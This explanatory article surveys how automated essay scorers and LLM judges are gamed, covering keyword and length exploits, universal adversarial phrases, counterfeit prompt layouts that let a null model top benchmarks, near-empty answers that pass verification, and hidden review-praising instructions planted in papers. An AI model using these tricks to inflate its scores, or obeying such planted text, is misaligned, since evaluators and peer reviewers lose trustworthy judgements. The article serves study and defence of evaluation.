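# How automated scores can be gamed by the content they grade

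## What does an automated score measure, and why can the graded text change it?

An automated grader is a program that takes a piece of writing and returns a score. The first one for student essays appeared in 1966, and several companies have sold such software to schools and testing bodies since the 1990s. Today the grader is often a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from an enormous amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers use language models to score other models' answers on tests, and developers use the scores to train new models. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) suggests also using them in scientific peer review, where submissions have grown sharply.

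An automated score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for true quality. A school wants to know how well a student writes, and a journal wants to know whether a paper is sound. True quality is whatever the score is supposed to measure, which might be the judgement of careful experts or agreement with an answer that someone has checked. A proxy is useful as long as it moves together with true quality, but an author can change a text's score without changing its true quality.

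### Score, quality and error

Write S(x) for the score that a grader gives to a text x, and Q(x) for the true quality of that text on the same scale. Then

S(x) = Q(x) + E(x)

where E(x) is the error, meaning whatever is left over. The equation cannot be false, because E is simply the difference between the other two. Its use is to separate two ways of getting a higher score. A writer can improve the text, which raises Q, or can look for a version of the text that the grader overrates, which raises E.

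The error in an automated score is mostly systematic, so it doesn't average out over repeated gradings as random noise would. If a program overrates long words, an essay full of them will score too high every time someone submits it. Some graders also vary a little at random from run to run, but the rest of the error depends on the text, so writers can change it by changing what they write.

Suppose a student has five drafts of an essay, and a careful expert would give each one 3 out of 6. The program gives them 3, 2, 2, 3 and 5. The average is 3, so anyone who checked the program on these five drafts would find no bias. But the student hands in the draft that got 5, and so receives a score two points higher than the expert would give.

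Other kinds of scoring have some protection against this. A bank that scores a loan application, for example, can compare the stated income with tax records. A grader of text usually has only the text, and the author chose every word of it. An author who can run the grader can keep revising until a version scores well, and one who can't may still know or guess what such programs tend to reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes this same equation and shows that the damage from this search depends on how often very large errors occur. The harm is slight when errors are normally distributed, but when their distribution has a heavy enough tail, the top-scoring texts can get worse as their scores rise.

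### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general observation is much older than language models. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The best-known version comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She gave the example of exams, writing that the more a result becomes an expectation, the less well it distinguishes between students.

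Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, probably came first. It holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell thought achievement tests in schools could be good indicators under ordinary teaching, but that they lost this value and damaged the teaching once test scores became its goal.

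Both laws describe a tendency but don't explain what causes it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies four mechanisms. The definitions below follow the paper's, and each has an example from grading.

- *Regressional*: whoever selects the highest scores also selects the largest positive errors. A committee that gives scholarships to the ten essays with the best machine scores will find them, on average, somewhat weaker than their scores, even if no student knew that a machine was marking.
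- *Extremal*: a relationship that held for ordinary texts breaks down for extreme ones. Among essays of 200 to 600 words the longer ones may well be better, but that is no guide to an essay of 5,000 words made of one paragraph pasted over and over.
- *Causal*: the feature goes along with quality without producing it, so adding the feature adds no quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate this. Informative answers tend to be long, yet padding an answer does not make it informative.
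- *Adversarial*: somebody with different goals shapes the text to suit the measure. A student who wants the grade more than the learning finds out what the program counts and supplies it.

The right response depends on the mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional kind as unavoidable, since no proxy is exact, but it is also the easiest to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends ordinary Bayesian reasoning, since someone who knows how noisy the scores are can mark down the highest ones by the right amount. The extremal kind comes with less warning, because the relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure changes abruptly once the texts leave the familiar range. The causal kind can occur without anyone cheating. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher drills general test-taking skills, and scores on two tests then agree less than they used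 to.

The adversarial kind matters most for graded text, because an author with an interest in the score can bring about any of the other three on purpose. A student who pads an essay, for example, has an adversarial motive and exploits a causal weakness. Tuning an essay this way also undermines the statistical correction. A committee can mark scores down by the usual error, but it learned that error from essays that nobody had tuned to the program. Once some students tune theirs, the correction still fits everyone else's essays but is too small for the tuned ones.

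### Essay-scoring software, 1966 to 2020

Automated essay scoring began in 1966 with Project Essay Grade, by the educational researcher Ellis Page. Computers of that time could not process an essay's meaning, so Page looked for features they could count that tended to accompany good writing. He called each of these stand-ins a "prox". He used a statistical fit to weight the counts so that their weighted sum matched human raters' marks as closely as possible. The match was close enough that Page reported nobody could tell the program's marks from a human rater's.

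Later systems applied the same principle to different measures. The US National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2013) gave examples in a position statement against machine scoring. Some programs measured the sophistication of vocabulary by the average length of the words and how common they were. Some measured the development of ideas by the number and length of the sentences in a paragraph. These statistics make some sense for students who are simply trying to write well, but a student can change them in a few minutes without having any new ideas.

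The best-known program of the next generation was e-rater, made by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admission test for graduate schools. In *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, Burstein and Chodorow reported average agreement of about 92% between e-rater and human readers, the same as between the readers themselves.

Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a persistent critic of these programs, writes in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that advocates first justified automated essay scoring by its close match to human marks, but that this match turned out to be insufficient evidence that the programs measured writing ability. In the terms used above, high agreement shows that E is small for the sort of essay in the sample, but not how large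 E becomes for an essay written to make it large. NCTE also complained that testing bodies trained their human raters to mark as the programs do, for instance by telling them not to judge whether the information in an essay was accurate. If so, part of the agreement came from making the human raters mark more like the program.

For an ETS study, *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing specialists, linguists, language testing experts and computer experts to write essays that would trick e-rater into scoring them higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers and e-rater then scored the same essays. According to the summary in NCTE's bibliography, two human readers came within one point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater and a human reader did so only 65% of the time.

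Comparing those two figures shows that the trick essays were hard to mark only by e-rater's method. If they had been strange enough to confuse anyone, the human readers would have disagreed with each other too, and they hardly did. The program also scored essays too high more often than too low. It gave a 6, its top score, to some essays that people marked very low. Some of these repeated whole paragraphs, and others borrowed key phrases from the question and then merely agreed with the statement they were supposed to analyse.

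The essays that e-rater scored too low had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. Writers with those habits lose points even if they have never heard of the program. So besides giving people a way to game the score, the error penalizes some of the better writers and gives them a reason to write worse.

Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might fail to give accurate evaluations if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a short account of the work, reports that ETS repaired the fault exposed by the repeated paragraphs. Later versions flag essays with that kind of repetition and send them to human raters. The repair is sensible but narrow, because it addresses only the repetition that the invited writers happened to try and not other tricks they didn't think of.

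Perelman and a few collaborators built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which turns one to three words into a whole essay of fluent nonsense. The work took four weeks, with one meeting a week. BABEL's essays got high scores from all four scoring engines the group could access: e-rater, LightSide, the classroom product My Access, and EASE, from the online-course venture edX. The group never tested Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor. When a New York Times reporter asked Pearson in 2012 to let Perelman use it, a vice president refused, saying Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

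BABEL is a cleaner demonstration than the ETS study in one respect. Its essays have no merit, whereas the skilled writers invited for the ETS study could produce trick essays with some. Q is therefore at the bottom of the scale for a BABEL essay, and practically the whole score is error. Four engines from different makers all gave BABEL essays high scores, which suggests that the fault lay more in the shared approach of counting surface features than in one company's choice of features. However, the group reached e-rater by paying for practice essays on an ETS website, so those scores show how the program marks alone. In an exam where a person also reads the essay, that reader would have caught the nonsense at once.

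Prepared text can also fool human raters. Raters who look for memorised templates in test answers often give the first one they see the benefit of the doubt, and recognise it as a template only after seeing nearly the same wording several times. A program with fixed weights doesn't learn from this repetition, so it keeps making the same mistake.

By 2020 the same weakness had appeared in the grading of ordinary homework. During the pandemic more than 20,000 American schools used Edgenuity, an online class platform that marked some short answers automatically. In September 2020 The Verge reported that a twelve-year-old in Los Angeles had got 50% on his first history assignment. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* recounts that the boy told his mother the mark had arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers, and she realised that no teacher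 could have read them. They worked out that the program was checking for particular words, and his marks rose to 100%.

Edgenuity's grader scored some activities by keywords. According to the company's website, as quoted in The Independent, an answer to one of these activities earned 0% if it contained none of the keywords and 100% if it contained at least one, regardless of what else it said. The easiest way to exploit this rule is to paste the question into the answer box, since the question is likely to contain a keyword. Two students at other schools told The Verge that they did this. One of them had received full credit "pretty much every time" for a semester, according to the passage reproduced in Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*. Another student submitted batches of related words when he had no idea of the answer, and that worked more often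 than not.

A few students talking to one reporter cannot show how common the practice was, and Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* notes that short answers made up only a small portion of the assigned work. The mechanism is not in doubt, though, because the company published it. Edgenuity said in its defence that the algorithm gave teachers "scoring guidance" and was not supposed to replace their grading. The education blog Curmudgucation (2020) answered that junk guidance is of little use to a teacher. Students objected, more practically, that they saw no sign of teachers using their power to review the marks. One told The Verge that if the teachers were looking at the answers, they did not care. In 2001, ETS advised keeping a human scorer beside the machine, but this protects a score only if the human reads the text.

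The evidence is more favorable to automated scoring when little depends on the score. NCTE's bibliography is mostly hostile to the software, but it includes a study by ETS and the New Jersey Institute of Technology that used automated scores in a writing course. The researchers concluded that the scores could warn instructors early about which students needed help, although they also worried that relying too much on the scores would focus attention on errors and length. Students have little to gain by gaming a score used this way. NCTE worried more about tests with consequences, where gaming sorts students by whether they know the tricks rather than by how well they write.

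### What changes when a language model does the grading

A language model that someone has prompted or trained to judge a text is an AI grader; much of the literature calls it "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. An AI reviewer is an AI grader that writes a review of a scientific paper and rates it. Gu and colleagues define the general case in one line:

evaluation ← P(x ⊕ C)

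Here x is the text to be graded, and C is the context, usually a prompt with the instructions and criteria. The sign ⊕ means combining the two into one input, with x at the beginning, middle or end. P is the language model, which produces the evaluation as it produces any other text, piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it.

Unlike e-rater, a language model can grade a text without anyone choosing features. A person describes a good text in ordinary language and can change the criteria by editing a sentence. This avoids a limitation of older automatic measures for translations and summaries, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference version. Gu and colleagues point out that these measures do poorly on stories or instructional texts, where a good answer can use quite different words. A language model's score can depend on whether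 an argument addresses the question, and pasting in a list of keywords isn't guaranteed to affect it.

Page could have printed his list of features and their weights, and anyone could have seen that length mattered. A language model has no such list, because it learns its own stand-ins for quality in training and they are spread over billions of unlabeled numbers. The equation S = Q + E still holds, but the people who run the grader no longer know where E is large, so they and anyone who wants to exploit it have to find out by experiment.

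In absolute scoring the grader gives one text a number on a fixed scale. Scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10 are common, and some graders use 0 to 100. A made-up prompt for grading a summary might run:

> Rate the summary below for accuracy and clarity, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Give the number first, then one sentence of explanation. Article: [the article]. Summary: [the summary].

The model might return "4. The summary reports the main finding correctly but leaves out how many people took part." An ordinary program then extracts and stores the 4. Gu and colleagues warn that small changes in a prompt's wording can shift the results. A score of 4 is therefore specific to the model and prompt that produced it. The same model could give the same summary a 3 if the instructions asked about "completeness" instead.

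In comparative scoring, the grader reads two texts and judges which is better. Some prompts force a choice, while others allow a tie, and some of those distinguish a tie between two good texts from a tie between two bad ones. To rank a larger set, someone runs many such comparisons and, in the simplest scheme, counts how often each text wins. The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 190 for twenty texts. But language models agree with human judges better when they compare texts than when they assign scores, according to research that Gu and colleagues cite.

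Absolute scoring and pairwise comparison are vulnerable to different errors. Suppose a grader compares two texts as if it scored each one and picked the higher score. Then text A beats text B whenever Q(A) + E(A) is larger than Q(B) + E(B), and an error that both texts share cancels out. If the grader overrates long texts and both texts are long, length does not affect which one wins, whereas absolute scoring would have inflated both scores. If only one text is padded, the error does not cancel, and the weaker text can win. Comparison therefore removes the grader's general generosity or severity, but it does not protect against a trick that only one author has found.

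The sign ⊕ in the definition is easy to overlook, but it marks the largest difference from older software. Project Essay Grade kept its rules in the program and treated the essay as data, so no sentence in an essay could alter a rule. A language model receives the grader's instructions and the author's text as one stream of words. Headings or quotation marks can show where the graded text starts and stops, but they are part of the same stream, and the model can rely only on what it learned in training to distinguish instructions it should follow from sentences it should judge. An author can therefore imitate the features of a good text and also add instructions meant to change how the text is graded. Some scientific papers have included such instructions where human readers would not notice them.

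## How can a few words, or an empty answer, win top marks from an AI grader?

An AI grader reads its instructions and the graded text as one stream of words, which gives an author three ways to get a high score without doing the task. The author can include a command, such as a request for full marks, that the grader may follow. They can search for odd wordings that get arbitrary scores because nothing like them appeared in the grader's training. They can also write only what looks like the start of a good answer.

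Commands, odd wordings and promising openings work for different reasons. A command works on a grader that follows instructions well but cannot identify who wrote them. An odd wording exploits the extremal kind of Goodhart's law because it lies far outside the range of ordinary texts. A promising opening exploits the causal kind because good answers often begin by saying that reasoning will follow, but saying so doesn't make an answer good.

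*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes JudgeDeceiver as the first attack to use automatic optimization to inject instructions into an AI grader. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that between 25% and 46% of simpler injection attacks succeeded against graders built on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were leading models in 2023 and 2024.

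### Four words that raised almost any score

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) asked whether adding the same short phrase to the end of any text could raise its score. They used two collections of machine-written text that people had already scored. SummEval has 100 passages with 16 summaries of each, and TopicalChat has 60 conversations with 6 possible replies to each.

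In the absolute-scoring tests, the grader gave a mark from 1 to 5. A language model produces such a mark by assigning a probability to every possible next word, including each of the five digits. The study combined those probabilities into an expected score:

ŝ(x) = Σ k · P(k | x, d), summed over k = 1 to K

x is the text, d is the passage or conversation it belongs to, K is the top score, and P(k | x, d) is the probability of the score k. If a grader assigns probabilities of 20% to a score of 3, 50% to 4 and 30% to 5, the expected score is 4.1. Adding a word that moves ten percentage points from 3 to 4 raises the expected score to 4.2, although the most likely mark is still 4. A search can therefore use the expected score to find and build on small improvements that don't change the printed mark.

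A cheat mainly wants to come out ahead of the other texts, so the ideal phrase is the one that gives the altered text the best average rank among unaltered rivals. Working out that rank for every possible phrase would have cost too much. Raina and colleagues instead built the phrase one word at a time, choosing at each step the word that raised the average expected score most:

next word = arg max over w of the average, over texts x, of ŝ(x ⊕ δ ⊕ w)

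In this formula, δ is the phrase so far, and w stands for each word in turn from a long list of English words. The phrase doesn't have to make sense. The search needed only 40 summaries, or 24 conversation replies, to find a phrase. The researchers then tested it on passages and conversations that the search had not used.

A student or a company would rarely have access to the real grader's probabilities. So the researchers searched for phrases using a surrogate, FlanT5-xl, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, and then tried those phrases on other graders. They also ran the search with the surrogate doing comparative scoring, where a text's score is its average probability, in percent, of beating the other texts. An average text scores 50. They gave the grader each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second text.

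These are the surrogate's scores before and after the researchers added four words:

| What the grader judged | Absolute score (1 to 5) | Comparative score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50 → 51.3 |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50 → 57.1 |
| Replies, overall quality | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50 → 53.9 |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50 → 54.1 |

The two methods can be compared by rank, though their scales are not directly comparable. Four words put nearly every altered text in first place under absolute scoring, but the altered texts moved up only slightly under comparison.

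Raina and colleagues attribute the greater weakness of absolute scoring to how little the search has to find. It only needs inputs that the model handles poorly and happens to score highly. In a comparison, the grader's input also includes an unaltered text, and the phrase has to work whatever that text is.

The phrase worked far better on absolute scores than on comparisons even when the surrogate graded about as well both ways. For the continuity of replies, its absolute marks and its comparisons both had a correlation of about 0.43 with human marks. For the overall quality of summaries, the correlation was 0.25 for absolute marks and 0.55 for comparisons, so worse grading may explain some of the difference there.

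The researchers tried only the absolute-scoring phrases on larger models (Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5), with mixed results. All three models were very susceptible when judging the continuity of replies. The phrases worked less well when the more powerful models judged overall quality, and results on summaries were uneven. GPT-3.5 was more susceptible to shorter phrases than to longer ones, possibly because the later words were suited to quirks of the surrogate. These graders are now old, so the figures are out of date, but the method applies to any grader whose scores someone can query.

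### Longer answers, and a correction for length

An author can exploit a grader's preference for long answers without running a search. The effect is easiest to see in benchmarks that rank chatbots. The website Chatbot Arena ranks them by human votes, but collecting enough votes for a new model can take weeks or months. AlpacaEval is a cheaper substitute. It gives the new model 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The new model's win rate is the average probability that the grader prefers its answer.

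Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much the win rate depends on length. They took the baseline model, whose win rate against its own ordinary answers is 50% by definition, and changed only the instruction about detail. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when they asked for concise answers and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Asking for detail could also change how models ranked against each other. Claude 2.1 normally ranked below the open model Mixtral, with a win rate of 15.7% to Mixtral's 18.3%, but reached 24.4% when the researchers asked it for detail.

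Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, quote AlpacaEval figures in which people preferred the longer answer 64% of the time and GPT-4 did so 68% of the time. Because these rates were similar, AlpacaEval's designers did not at first correct for length. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, however, AI systems could game the grader's bias in ways that human bias would probably not have allowed.

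The correction of Dubois and colleagues asks what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. It starts by fitting this formula to the grader's past decisions:

P(m beats b) = logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The θ terms stand for the general quality of the model m and the baseline b. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the usual size of such differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the decision. The tanh function makes the effect level off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The last term, which contains γₓ, accounts for some instructions being harder for one model than for another. After fitting the formula, one sets the length term to zero and averages the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions.

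With this correction, the baseline model's results ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% as the researchers changed the instruction about detail. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the sample of 38 models was too small to rule out chance. Open models trained on human feedback lost the most places. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with those models having exploited the grader's preference for length.

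Correcting for length can create a new loophole. If a developer cut short the answers on which a model did badly, the formula would attribute the losses to length and discount them. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on φ, so that the formula attributes poor results to the model first. Some room for gaming remained. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers trained a small Llama 3 model to obey length limits, and could move its corrected win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the length they asked for.

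### One answer to every question

Zheng and colleagues tested AI-graded benchmarks with a "null model", a program that ignores the question and returns the same text every time. A person would never prefer that text to a real answer, so practically all of its score is error.

The first fixed texts were written to persuade the grader. Some claimed to meet every criterion, and one told the grader to choose it. All of them had win rates below 1% with GPT-4 as the grader.

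An answer that imitated the layout of the grading prompt did much better. AlpacaEval's prompt presents an instruction and two answers in a fixed format. The cheating answer contained a fake comparison in that format, and GPT-4 judged it instead of the real one. The researchers also exploited GPT-4's tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, and they designed the text to win in either position. They strengthened it with a meaningless prefix, which they tuned by making random changes and keeping those that worked best on GPT-4. They tuned it on a public set of instructions because they assumed a cheater could not see the benchmark's own.

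The results below compare the null model with the best verified entry on each leaderboard before October 2024. Arena-Hard-Auto is another comparative benchmark, with 500 instructions. MT-Bench has 80 instructions and gives absolute scores from 1 to 10.

| Benchmark | Best verified model | Null model, layout only | Null model, with tuned prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
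| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 82.6 | 67.2 | 83.0 |
| MT-Bench | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The length correction raised the cheat's score even further because the fixed answer is short, and the formula in effect gives short answers extra credit for winning. The correction removes only the part of the error that depends on length, and the null model's score came from another part of the error.

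The null model's answer worked against graders that compare two texts, where Raina and colleagues' phrases had failed. It worked mainly because it replaced the real comparison with a false one, so the quality of the rival answer made no difference. With Raina and colleagues' phrases, the grader still compared the text containing the phrase with the other text.

The two studies also put different amounts of effort into their searches. Raina and colleagues chose four dictionary words using a small surrogate model, whereas Zheng and colleagues tuned their prefix on the grader they wanted to fool. On GPT-4, a tuned string without the counterfeit layout was ineffective. On the open model Llama 3 70B, the layout alone reached a corrected win rate of only 0.4%, but adding a tuned prefix raised this to 95.1%. The layout alone may have failed because Llama 3 70B follows instructions less well than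 GPT-4. Having a grader compare answers therefore makes it harder to fool with a simple attack developed on another model, but protects much less against a long search on the grader itself.

A leaderboard would reject a model that gives everyone the same reply as soon as someone looked at its answers. A cheat would do better to attach the manipulative text to genuine answers. Zheng and colleagues did this with answers from GPT-3.5, which raised the answers' win rate above 90% with Llama 3 as the grader.

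For readers of AI model rankings, ordinary tuning for length or style is probably a more common problem than outright fraud. A lead of a few points on an AI-graded benchmark is weak evidence, since asking a model for more or less detail could change its score by nearly ten points even after the correction. The 0.98 correlation with human votes is reassuring about the models in the sample, but it doesn't show that the score is reliable for a model whose developer has tuned it to the grader, a problem that essay-scoring software also had.

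### Answers with almost nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that AI graders often accept submissions that contain no answer, even when the graders are given a correct answer and only have to check whether the submission matches it. The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training began to produce little except stock opening phrases, and its grader kept accepting them.

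They then tested ten such responses. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were phrases that typically precede a worked solution, including the word for "solution" in four languages. The questions came from five sets, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general knowledge. Each grader was given the question, the reference answer and the response, and had to output yes or no. None of the responses answered the question, so every yes was a false positive.

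| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of question. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as correct for 57.7% of the questions in MATH, a set of high-school problems, but for almost none in a set that mixed many subjects. Someone who tested it only on the mixed set would have thought it safe from this trick.

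Ordinary validation would not have revealed the weakness either. Qwen2.5 72B accepted two thirds of the empty responses, even though its agreement with human markers on 500 real answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Zhao and colleagues have a partial explanation. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the problem itself and then compared the reference answer with its own solution instead of the submitted response. A blank answer would then pass whenever the grader solved the problem correctly. The researchers suspect that large models in general tend to do this. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, so that the grader had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5 72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a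 set of open-ended reasoning questions. So the explanation fits mathematics well, but something else must cause most of the errors on open-ended questions.

The ten responses belong to a larger family. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for short strings that the grader's own language model rates as likely at that point in a solution. Unlike the odd word sequences of Raina and colleagues, a model might write these strings by itself. They tested six open-weight graders on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, over 90% of the wrong answers passed when one of these strings replaced the answer.

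That figure overstates the danger from any single string, because Li and colleagues counted a question as lost if any string in a large pool worked, and one pool had 936 strings. The median rate for a single string was 30.3%. The strings also fooled graders much less often when the researchers added them to a complete wrong answer instead of replacing it. The false-positive rate was then 27.5% for a small Llama grader and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma graders, though it was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a model specially trained to grade mathematics. The rates were apparently lower because the grader could reject the wrong final answer, which is missing from a blank response or a mere opening.

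The weakness extends beyond yes-or-no grading. Li and colleagues tried strings they had found with a small Llama model on a much larger grader that gives scores from 1 to 5. The grader normally gave 37.7% of a set of rejected answers a 4 or better, and the strings raised this to 80.9%.

### When an AI grader decides whether a safety test succeeded

AI graders also decide the outcome of many safety tests in which researchers try to make a model produce harmful text, using specially written prompts called jailbreaks. There are usually too many outputs for people to read, so a grader flags those it classifies as harmful. The attack success rate is commonly the share of harmful requests for which the grader flags at least one output.

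This definition rewards persistence. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, and that its mistakes are independent. After N harmless outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ᴺ

If a grader has a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing each independent attempt, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 63% over 1,000 attempts and over 99.9% over 10,000. Nobody has to write anything to fool the grader, because picking the highest-scoring of many outputs also picks out the grader's mistakes. This is the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. A popular attack called Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts for each request, with small random changes to the prompt.

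*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked how often such flags are right. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs that an AI grader had scored as harmful, using a scale from 1 to 5. They counted an output as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs (22%) were harmful under this fairly broad definition. The paper gives the percentage as 78%, but that seems to be a slip, because it also says that the lowest harm ratings were the most common.

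The researchers then gave four other safety graders a selection of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the graders did only slightly better. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on Gemma 27B's. A stricter or more lenient threshold would not have helped much, because the graders' scores barely separated harmful outputs from harmless ones. For some requests, the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

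Every output in the study had already triggered one grader, so easy cases such as plain refusals were missing, and the results don't show that safety graders generally do no better than chance. But the flagged outputs determine a reported success rate. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that people had confirmed. Another attack in the study used a grader's verdicts to steer its search directly. Across the attacks, human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as the search went on.

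A safety ranking can therefore place an attack higher because it produces false alarms, or make a model look unsafe because someone attacked it more times. The grader may also miss harmful outputs, but the study could not count these misses because people read only the flagged outputs. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes the Emoji Attack, a deliberate way to cause such misses. The attacker has the model scatter emojis through its harmful reply, which breaks words into pieces that the grader doesn't recognize.

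### What graders in 2026 still get wrong

The leading graders of 2026 cope much better with text that addresses them directly. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus and Haiku models on 300 items from two benchmarks for AI graders. The researchers added one of three texts to the wrong answer: a note claiming that someone had verified the answer, an imitation of a system message, or a simple assertion that the answer was correct.

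These additions often backfired. Haiku picked the right answer 74.6% of the time without them and 88.1% of the time with the fake verification note, which suggests that it treated the note as evidence against the answer it was attached to. The graders' instructions may explain part of this. The researchers also used three fixed texts and did not search for wordings suited to each grader, so their test was milder than Zheng and colleagues' test of GPT-4.

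The stronger models also no longer show many of the simpler biases. Researchers wrote 80 pairs of answers by hand to expose known weaknesses in AI graders. GPT-5.6 and Opus chose correctly 96% to 98% of the time, and Haiku did so 76% of the time.

Tone still had a large effect. The study found that GPT-5.6 without its reasoning mode kept only 9% of its verdicts when answers were rewritten in an angry tone, and Opus kept about 42% when they were rewritten in a sad tone.

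Fake citations changed roughly 30% of verdicts for every grader that generates text, including Opus when it reasoned before answering. Good answers often cite sources, so citations are a reasonable sign of quality as long as authors don't invent them. A grader given only the text cannot check the sources, and a made-up reference can look exactly like a real one.

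## Do instructions hidden in papers sway AI reviewers?

Journals and conferences ask a few researchers to review each submitted paper. Each reviewer writes a report, usually with a rating or recommendation, and an editor then decides whether to accept the paper. Many publishers forbid reviewers from using a language model to do this work, but some reviewers do so anyway. An author who expects this can hide an instruction in the paper for the model to give a favorable review. In experiments, the effect of such instructions has ranged from none to turning nearly every rejection into an acceptance.

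### Hidden instructions in real papers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 papers on arXiv, from 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions to AI tools, according to *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026). Researchers post papers on arXiv, often before any journal has reviewed them. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) puts the number at 18. The instructions ranged from a simple request for praise to a detailed framework for evaluating the paper. After they were discovered, one author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the instructions as a test of whether reviewers were using AI.

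In October 2026 the Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published a paper containing a hidden instruction for a model to disregard its earlier instructions, write a positive review at once and leave out anything negative. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn, and on 19 November the publisher announced that it had retracted the paper. According to the retraction notice, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the hidden prompt was in the data availability statement, and the authors confirmed adding it to the revised manuscript.

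Taylor & Francis retracted the paper because the hidden prompt broke its editorial policies. This shows what the authors tried to do, but not that any reviewer used AI or that the instruction helped the paper get accepted. Authors usually revise a manuscript after a first round of reviews, so the hidden text probably reached only a later round. The journal also missed the text while preparing the article for publication, which Arsel took as a sign that the final copyediting had failed.

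Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found another hidden prompt while searching for them out of curiosity, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). It was inside a figure in a paper on the preprint server SSRN, in tiny letters the same color as the graph behind them. The journal version does not contain the text.

### Why a person and a model can read different text

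A PDF file stores each character with its font, size, color and position, which a PDF viewer uses to draw the page. Software that prepares the file for a language model often copies only the characters, so white letters on a white background, or letters too small for a person to read, come out as ordinary text.

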